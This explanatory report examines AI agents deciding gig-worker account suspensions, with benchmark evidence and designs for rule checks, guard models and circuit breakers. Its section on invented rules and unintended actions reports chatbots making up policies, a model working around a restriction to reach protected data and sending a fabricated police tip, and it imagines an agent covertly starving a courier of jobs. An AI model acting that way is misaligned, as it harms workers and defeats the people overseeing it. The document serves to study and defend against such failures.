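Uber says a person reviews appeals. Workers have begun to use AI to contest deactivations. Tech Times UK's *Gig Workers Turn to ChatGPT to Fight Uber and Instacart Account Deactivations* (2026) describes a driver in Tennessee who used chatbots to draft a letter requesting arbitration and regained access about a week later, though the letter may not have been the reason.

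### Meta's agent against human reviewers

Meta's experts judged 397 difficult accounts, and Palma and colleagues compared the experts' answers with those of the agent and of trained, outsourced reviewers. They also tested a random forest, an older kind of statistical model, on the evidence the agent had collected. The published rates imply these counts:

| Who decided | Accounts flagged as hijacked | Wrongly flagged | Share of hijacked accounts found |
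|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 184 | 138 | 92% |
| Agent's evidence, learned rules | 74 | 41 | 66% |
| Agent's evidence, random forest | 60 | 33 | 54% |
| Human reviewers | 51 | 25 | 52% |

The agent alone made 113 more wrong flags than the human reviewers and found 20 more hijacked accounts. It was therefore the better choice only if missing a hijacked account does nearly six times as much harm as wrongly flagging an account. The learned rules removed 97 of the agent's 138 wrong flags. On a measure that combines both kinds of mistake, the difference between the learned rules and the human reviewers was too small to distinguish from chance.

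These figures are not rates of wrongful suspension. The most common mistake was to confuse a hijacked account with one whose real owner was breaking the rules, so some of the wrongly flagged owners were not innocent. The sample also left out easy cases, on which the agent was already precise. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model well behind the current best.

Smaller tests have had mixed results. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) compared an agent with a plain score threshold on 60 cases. The threshold was right in 43 and the agent in 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) used a language model to ban fraudsters in a simulated social network. The model banned no honest users and caught about three quarters of the malicious ones. But the honest users were also language models, which probably behave more predictably than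 real people, who buy new phones and change their names.

### More decisions, and linked ones

Fini's prices start at $0.49 per resolved case, which would buy about 55 seconds of a human reviewer's time at $32 an hour. At that price, a platform could investigate flags it used to ignore, which would catch more fraud but also expose more honest workers to mistakes. For example, an agent that makes half as many mistakes per case as a human reviewer but handles four times as many cases will wrongly suspend twice as many people.

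An agent can also take several actions because of one misreading. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of an empty doorstep, and an agent treats it as proof that the courier stole the meal. Within a minute it could refund the customer, deduct the money from the courier's pay, lower the courier's rating and close the account. A fixed rule usually controls only one of those steps. Anyone who later reviewed the closure would find a refund, a deduction and a low rating that seemed to support it, though all three came from the same mistake. No public case of this kind seems to involve a platform worker, so for now this is only a plausible risk.

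### Different answers to the same case

A fixed rule treats identical data identically, even when the rule is bad. A language model may give different answers to the same question. Yao and colleagues built a measure of this into tau-bench, a 2024 test in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's written policy. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is:

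pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. An agent that succeeds in five of six attempts has a success rate of 83%, but its pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Current models are far better, but they are still less reliable over repeated tries than on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four versions right four times each averaged 86%. For Claude Fable 5.2, which came ninth, the two figures were 93%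 and 74%.

Small differences between versions sometimes greatly changed the results. In one family about the position of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced 11 failures. On a platform, two couriers could send nearly identical photographs of a delivery and get opposite results.

Images caused 73% of the wrong answers. This is a concern for platforms because much of their evidence is photographs of licences, faces and doorsteps. Reading text in images was one of the models' worst tasks, although people found it among the easiest.

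These scores can't be converted into error rates for suspensions, because the researchers picked questions that at least one model had already failed and gave the models no tools or case file. People were inconsistent too. Individual human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, less often than the best models. A platform therefore can't assume that replacing agents with staff will make its decisions consistent.

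For most workers, an agent's average error rate matters more than perfect consistency, but even a low error rate adds up when a platform judges the same person repeatedly. If an agent reviews a courier's account once a month and is right 98% of the time, the courier has a 22% chance of at least one wrong decision in a year, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

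Much of the law on suspensions concerns procedure, such as giving notice and hearing the worker's answer. The best-known customer-service benchmark, tau2-bench (the successor to tau-bench), barely scores procedure. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tau2-bench tasks require the agent to carry out a request, and others require it to refuse one that the policy forbids. An agent that grants a forbidden refund fails because the refund changes the company's database.

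According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, full marks require that the database end in exactly the right state and that the agent tell the customer every required fact. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its judgement does not affect the score. An agent could therefore cancel a booking without asking the customer to confirm and still get full marks, if the booking was meant to be cancelled. OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5 on the telecom tasks in August 2025, a high score that does not show whether the agent followed the policy.

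*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored whether agents followed the required procedure separately from whether they reached the right result. It tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. In one banking task, a customer disputes a transaction and the agent has to explain that the bank needs written confirmation before it files the dispute. The agents reached the right result in 69% of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 14%. In banking, the figures were 94% and 6%.

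The 14% reflects a strict standard, because one missed requirement of any severity failed a run. None of the seven models is among today's best, and the fields tested don't include platform work. An overly strict AI judge probably doesn't explain the low figure, though. An expert who checked 120 runs used to develop the judge agreed with 95% of its verdicts that an agent had broken the procedure, but with only 70% of its verdicts that an agent had followed it.

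If platform agents behaved similarly, they might suspend a driver who deserved it but skip the notice or state the wrong grounds. The same error would harm an honest driver in the next case, because drivers need notice to correct a mistake in time.

### Invented rules and unintended actions

An agent can also apply a rule that doesn't exist. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In April 2025, a support bot for Cursor, an AI code editor, told customers who kept getting logged out that a policy limited each subscription to one device. There was no such policy, and some customers cancelled before the company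 corrected the answer.

Both bots only answered questions. With control over accounts, Cursor's bot could have enforced the rule it had made up.

Newer models can do more, and sometimes do things nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach protected data. These cases arose in testing and internal use, and Anthropic says the ones it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Workarounds would still be a serious problem on a platform. For example, an agent blocked from closing a courier's account might lower the courier's priority until no jobs arrived.

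One of the false submissions was a fabricated tip about an unsolved killing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model was running a test on randomly selected websites and posed as someone who might know about the case. An AI agent could fill in a platform's complaint form at least as easily.

### False complaints and appeals between agents

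Software already gives customers' complaints a lot of weight, so an agent would make this worse only if it were unusually credulous. There is some evidence that language models accept claims they have not checked. Du and colleagues report that, without safeguards, models reviewing sellers' appeals would say that a supplier's documents appeared authentic when the documents had not been verified. A model used this way agreed with the senior human reviewers in only 71% of cases.

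Researchers have begun to define tests for such behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts it as a violation if a customer-service agent "caves to emotional appeals", accepts a false claim of authority or refunds more than the customer paid. A platform would also need to test how the agent handles customers' complaints about couriers when there is no proof, using both false and true complaints.

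If an agent suspends a worker by mistake, a second agent reviewing the appeal may repeat the mistake. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that models often share mistakes, even when different companies built them. Among questions where at least three models failed on some version, 61% of the failures were on a single version of the question, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed on versions at random.

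A second agent that reviews decisions can also make a correct one wrong. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested two reviewing models on invented cases in two fields, and found that they corrected some wrong decisions but made some correct ones wrong. With an explicit menu of actions, one of the models no longer made any correct decisions wrong, but it also failed to make useful corrections. A suspended worker who appealed to such a reviewer would nearly always lose.

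The Digital Services Act already bars large platforms from letting software alone decide complaints from users in the EU. A person who merely approves the second agent's answer would add little, because people often defer to software.

AI may also change appeals by helping workers write them. A courier who writes poor English can now send a clear, well-organised reply, which should help the workers the surveys found most likely to lose access. Dishonest workers can do the same, so reviewers will have less reason to treat a fluent appeal as a sign of honesty. Robert Bruno, a labour relations professor quoted by Tech Times UK, thinks AI helps people who can't afford a lawyer but doubts that it can tailor an argument to a particular arbitrator.

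### What an agent can do that a threshold can't

Gregory Hardin lost his Uber account after logging in from a new iPhone. He told Walk-Morris that he had driven for the company for about two years and received high ratings. A rule that counts devices doesn't use that history. An AI agent could read his history, see that the account's bank details had not changed, and ask him whether he had bought a phone.

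Reading more context doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the 60 fraud cases, the agent could depart from the score and did slightly worse. Meta's agent read a lot of context and still made three wrong flags for every right one. The extra information seems to help most when a disciplined method, such as a tested set of rules, is used to weigh it afterwards.

There is better evidence for having the system ask for missing information before it decides. Du and colleagues found that senior reviewers often overturned a rejection because they had checked something the first reviewer had not, such as a supplier database. That information could not be inferred from the original file. The researchers made their system list the checks behind each conclusion and let it request whatever was missing, such as an original purchase invoice. Agreement with the senior reviewers rose from 71% to 88%. It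 reached 96% when the system could also consult similar past cases, and stayed at about that level in live use.

The system can agree with senior reviewers and still be wrong, because it would also learn their mistakes. The paper also stresses that the system never approved an appeal that the reviewers would have rejected. That protects the marketplace against dishonest sellers, but honest sellers need to know how often the system wrongly rejected their appeals. Asking for an invoice at least gives them another chance.

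An agent can cheaply write thousands of questions specific to each case. It could ask Hardin about the phone and a courier accused of theft about the building's lobby. Such questions are easier to answer than a standard form, which a platform could send to every flagged worker without an agent. This ability may be the strongest argument for using agents before a suspension, provided the account stays open while the agent waits for the reply.

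Agents can also write reasons specific to each case. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites large randomised trials in which feedback from a language model led academic peer reviewers to write more specific and usable comments. The paper suggests the same approach for explaining moderation decisions to users who appeal. Such explanations would improve on Uber's vague notices in Australia.

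However, well-written reasons can mislead. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, the agent often gave a coherent explanation even when it had changed a correct decision into a wrong one. A reason is useful to a worker if it names a fact they can check, such as a delivery date. If it only describes a "pattern of suspicious behaviour", the worker has no specific claim to answer, and good prose makes that harder to notice.

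### The comparison that would settle it

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) notes that claims of better fraud detection usually rest on offline tests. It recommends separately reporting the effects on people, including reviewers' accuracy and what happens to users. A platform could produce that evidence for wrongful suspensions from its own cases.

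The test would draw a random sample of flagged accounts. The existing rule, the agent and trained reviewers would each decide every case without seeing the others' answers, and none of these answers would affect the worker. Independent investigators would then judge each case from the full file and the worker's reply. If the rule would have suspended 20% of innocent workers and the agent 15%, a sample with 1,000 innocent workers would be enough to detect the difference. The invented platform described earlier flagged about that many innocent workers.

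The platform would also have to count missed violations. To check whether the agent treats similar cases alike, it should run the agent several times on each case, and again with irrelevant details changed, such as the worker's name or the order of the complaints.

Such a test would still miss the effect of volume, because all three would decide the same cases. A live trial could measure that effect. The platform would randomly assign workers to the rule, the agent or human review for several months, with a person confirming each suspension where the law requires one. It should assign workers rather than individual flags, because an agent may investigate people whom the old rule would never have flagged. The main measures would be the number of innocent workers suspended per 10,000 and the days of work they lost, compared with the harm done by guilty workers in each group.

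## How is a check built into the software, and does it work for AI agents?

If software can suspend an account directly, a fault in that software can bypass any check. The usual remedy is to take away its power to act, so that it can only propose a suspension, a deduction or a price. The same design works whether the proposal comes from a fixed rule, a fraud model or an AI agent:

1. The deciding system submits a proposal. It has no permission to change the account itself.
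2. A separate component tests the proposal against written rules, using facts it reads from the platform's own records.
3. That component executes the proposal, refuses it or holds it.
4. If it holds the proposal, a reviewer looks at the evidence and the worker's reply, then approves or refuses.
5. The component logs the proposal, the test results and the outcome. Neither the deciding system nor the reviewer can edit the log.

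### One suspension request

Take the courier from the earlier example, whom customers in one building blame for missing meals that someone else is stealing from the lobby. An agent's request to suspend the account might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 4471, Monday 7 December 2026, 14:02 |
| Proposed by | Fraud agent, version 12 |
| Action | Suspend courier 8812 for seven days |
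| Ground | Theft of orders, section 4.2 of the policy |
| Evidence | Six complaints, with GPS traces and delivery photographs |
| Courier's reply | None yet |
| Test result (rules version 31) | Hold: no notice sent, no human approval |
| If nobody decides by Wednesday, 14:02 | Request lapses, account stays open |
| Needed to undo it | Reopen the account, restore the rating, pay lost earnings |
| Outcome | Open |

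The testing component confirms that section 4.2 exists and that the six complaints are in the database. It finds no record of a notice, so it holds the request and sends the courier a question about the six deliveries. The courier replies that every meal was left in the lobby, as the customers had asked. On Tuesday a reviewer sees that all six complaints come from one address and that the photographs show the bags by the door. The reviewer refuses the request and enters the reason, and the courier loses no working time. Over a year, such entries would also give the platform much of the data on mistaken flags that the public evidence lacks.

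### When the queue or the check fails

The time-out matters most when reviewers are busy. Suppose the component holds 60 cases a day and staff can review 40, leaving 20 unreviewed. If those requests take effect when the time runs out, the platform suspends 20 people a day without review, about 14 of them innocent if the flags are as accurate as in the earlier invented example. If the requests lapse instead, about six guilty workers a day keep their accounts. Lapsing also gives the platform a reason to hire enough reviewers, whereas automatic suspension lets it save money by hiring too few. For dangerous cases, a better default is to alert a manager on duty before the time runs out.

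The checking software can also crash. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checks on an airline's customer-service agent and let an action proceed if the check crashed, so that a bug wouldn't block customers. For suspensions, it is usually safer to block the action, because an account that stays open for another hour seldom does much harm. For pay, the check should apply to deductions rather than payouts. If it blocks payouts when it crashes, nobody gets paid, whereas blocking deductions leaves pay unchanged.

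A missing fact can have the same effect as a crash, depending on how the rule is worded. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes rules that block an action until a condition holds from rules that block it while a condition holds. "No suspension until a reviewer has approved it" blocks the suspension if the approval record is missing, but "No suspension while a reply is waiting" allows it if the software can't find the reply. Platforms should therefore use the "until" form for notice and approval.

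### Changing the rules and undoing the effects

An agent that can edit the rules can approve its own proposals, so it should have no access to the rules. A fraud team judged only on losses shouldn't be able to loosen them alone either. A second person from outside the team should approve each change, and the log should record which version of the rules applied to each case.

Rules also need to be tested. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. It recommends test scenarios written by independent people and mutation tests, in which developers alter a rule to see whether the existing tests catch the change.

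When staff reverse a mistaken suspension, they should also reverse the other effects of the same mistake. If the agent also refunded six customers from the courier's pay and lowered the courier's rating, reopening the account doesn't restore the pay or the rating. The log should link all the effects to one request so that staff can undo them together. An approval should also work only once. In NOMOS, a customer's confirmation covers a single attempt, and the agent has to ask again if that attempt fails. On a platform, this rule would prevent an agent from using an approval for a seven-day suspension to close the account permanently later.

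### A circuit breaker for suspensions

Suppose a faulty update would suspend 2,000 accounts in an hour when 50 is normal. A circuit breaker set at three times the normal number would stop the suspensions at 150, after four and a half minutes, and the other 1,850 workers would keep their accounts. Staff should then review the 150 suspensions first, or reopen the accounts at once where there is no safety concern.

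A short delay can protect those 150 too. If every suspension waits ten minutes and the breaker counts proposed suspensions, it trips before any of them takes effect. The platform could exempt stolen accounts and reports of danger from the delay, with a separate breaker for each.

A slower fault can stay below the hourly limit of 150. For example, an update that raises suspensions to 120 an hour adds 1,680 a day. A second limit of 1,800 suspensions a day, 1.5 times the normal number, would stop it after 15 hours. A fault that affects only a small group can also stay below the hourly limit. If the software rejects a new licence format, it might suspend 40 drivers an hour in a city where one is normal, while the total across all cities rises only to about 90. Separate limits for each city and each reason would catch this.

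A real wave of fraud can also trip the breaker, so the breaker should hold the waiting proposals rather than delete them. Staff should be able to release them after checking a sample.

### Agents with fewer permissions

The simplest protection is to give an agent no dangerous tools. An agent that answers questions about late meals needs no tool for suspending couriers, and a fraud agent needs only a tool for requesting a suspension.

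The tool can also enforce the policy itself. In the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the cancellation tool cancels any booking that exists, even when the airline's policy forbids it. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures they observed with a cheap model left the database in the wrong state without producing an error message. The retail tools in the same benchmark already refuse many forbidden actions, and adding checks to them had no measurable benefit. A platform could build a suspension tool that refuses to run without the number of an approved request.

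### Rules enforced outside the model

Where an agent's tools are permissive, a separate program can examine each call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for approval. A platform could write a rule in the same form to hold any suspension that an agent proposes and no reviewer has approved.

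Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks by hand as short programs that read the booking database. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent with checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, because the program used the database instead of what the customer said. Without the checks, agents succeeded in at most one of 16 attempts.

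NOMOS automates the writing of rules. A language model turns each sentence of a policy into candidate rules, and ordinary code then checks them for faults. NOMOS had to repair or reject 29 of 79 candidates for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. One candidate blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. The researchers found another fault only by replaying old conversations, much as a platform can replay past jobs under a new pay formula. A rule for a telecom company forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company needs to send them. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 requests in conversations that had gone well.

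### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that assesses another agent's planned action. It can check for things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a message is misleading. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained one called Safiron, described in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*. It reads an agent's whole plan before the first step, labels it harmless or risky, names the type of risk and explains why.

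They tested it on Pre-Exec Bench, a set of 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Language models wrote the plans and inserted the risks, and human reviewers then removed implausible cases. The table compares the results with those of the rule-based systems.

| Work | Test tasks | Main result | False alarms | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Code, household robots, driving | Robot agent carried out no hazardous tasks in ten categories | 58 of 333 stopped programs were harmless | About 1 to 3 milliseconds per check |
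| Reddy and colleagues | Airline customer service | Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% | 63 of 320 blocks stopped a correct action | No time reported; no extra model calls |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline and retail customer service | Share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% (airline) and 30.8% to 6.9% (retail) | A separate rule set disagreed with none of 228 airline refusals and 6 of 159 retail ones | Microseconds |
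| Huang and colleagues | Written plans | Found 97.3% of risky plans | About 6.7% of harmless plans | 33 plans a second on eight H100 chips |

The false-alarm figures for Wang and Huang are calculated from their published results. Safiron's seemingly low false-alarm rate would still produce more false alarms than correct flags on a platform where risky plans are rare. In the test, 40% of plans were risky. If only 2% of a platform's plans were, Safiron would correctly flag about 195 of every 10,000 plans and wrongly flag about 660. Safiron also named the wrong type of risk for about a third of the risky plans it caught, which could mislead a reviewer. General models did much worse as guards. GPT-5 flagged 99% of the risky plans but also about 95% of the harmless ones, so it would have held nearly every plan.

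Rules have an advantage when the facts are in a database. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to audit the rule-based checker they used for scoring. The two disagreed on 77 database changes. According to the records, the model got the facts wrong in 30 of these cases and the checker in three. In four of its errors, the model decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy. Having a language model check every database change also made the simulated conversations take 74% longer.

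Some newer systems combine the two methods. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses executable checks for facts and a model's estimated probability for the remaining questions that need judgement. This division seems sensible for platforms, provided the model can add a hold but cannot remove one that the rules require.

Guards also differ in how much information they use. Safiron reviews the whole plan and can detect a harmful sequence, but it does this before the agent has learned anything new, such as the courier's reply. *StepGuard* (2026) can instead judge each proposed step together with the steps already taken. *PASTABench* (2026) notes that guards usually assess decisions separately, without this history, and so struggle to detect harm that builds up from harmless-looking steps.

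### How close the tests come to platform decisions

None of these studies tested suspensions, workers' pay or a platform's prices. *AgentSpec*'s tasks are the least like these decisions. Its rules stopped a robot from pouring water on a laptop and a car from running a red light. The robot also completed slightly fewer safe tasks with the rules (54.26%) than without them (58.62%). Pre-Exec Bench's eight types of risk include financial loss and discrimination, but its plans are synthetic and mostly concern other work.

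The airline tasks are the closest match to platform decisions because they involve a written policy, a customer database and actions that cost someone money. A program can often look up the conditions for a cancellation, as it can for a suspension. The check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action.

Checks on charges did worse. The check on baggage fees and allowances was right only 2 of the 42 times it blocked an action. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, all three violations that got through involved baggage charges, which the generated rules did not cover. These are small numbers from one benchmark, but they suggest platforms should test checks on pay and prices especially carefully.

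The agents in these tests were also weaker than today's best. Reddy and colleagues' main result came from GPT-4o-mini. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the same checks raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once. Better agents should break fewer rules, so the checks would have fewer violations to correct but would still raise false alarms.

An agent may still do the wrong thing after a check blocks its action. In one airline task, the same check kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. A platform should limit such retries and then pass the case to a person.

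### What a check can't establish

A rule engine can confirm that the platform sent a notice, waited two days and obtained an approval, but not whether the courier stole the meals. If the reviewer in the example had ignored the reply and clicked "approve", the decision would still have passed every rule. Even a check on procedure may be incomplete. Yu and colleagues could verify that a customer had said yes, but not that the agent had first explained what the customer was agreeing to. A program could likewise confirm that a notice exists without establishing whether it was specific enough to answer.

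Most guards also look for forbidden actions, as *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes, and may overlook a required step that never happened. A rule can catch a missing notice when the agent proposes the suspension. But if a reviewer clears a worker and nobody proposes to reopen the account, the guard has no action to test, so the platform needs a timer that checks for overdue steps.

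Approval requests can also overwhelm reviewers. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and the rules hold 400 of them for approval. Two reviewers working eight hours each would have 2.4 minutes per case, and tired reviewers may start approving without reading. If the platform allowed small refunds without review, up to a daily limit, and held only the 40 suspensions and large deductions, the reviewers would have 24 minutes per case.

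Grouping related cases, such as complaints from one building, also saves time. But the reviewer should still decide on each worker separately, because a reviewer who suspends 150 people with one click has hardly made a decision about any of them.
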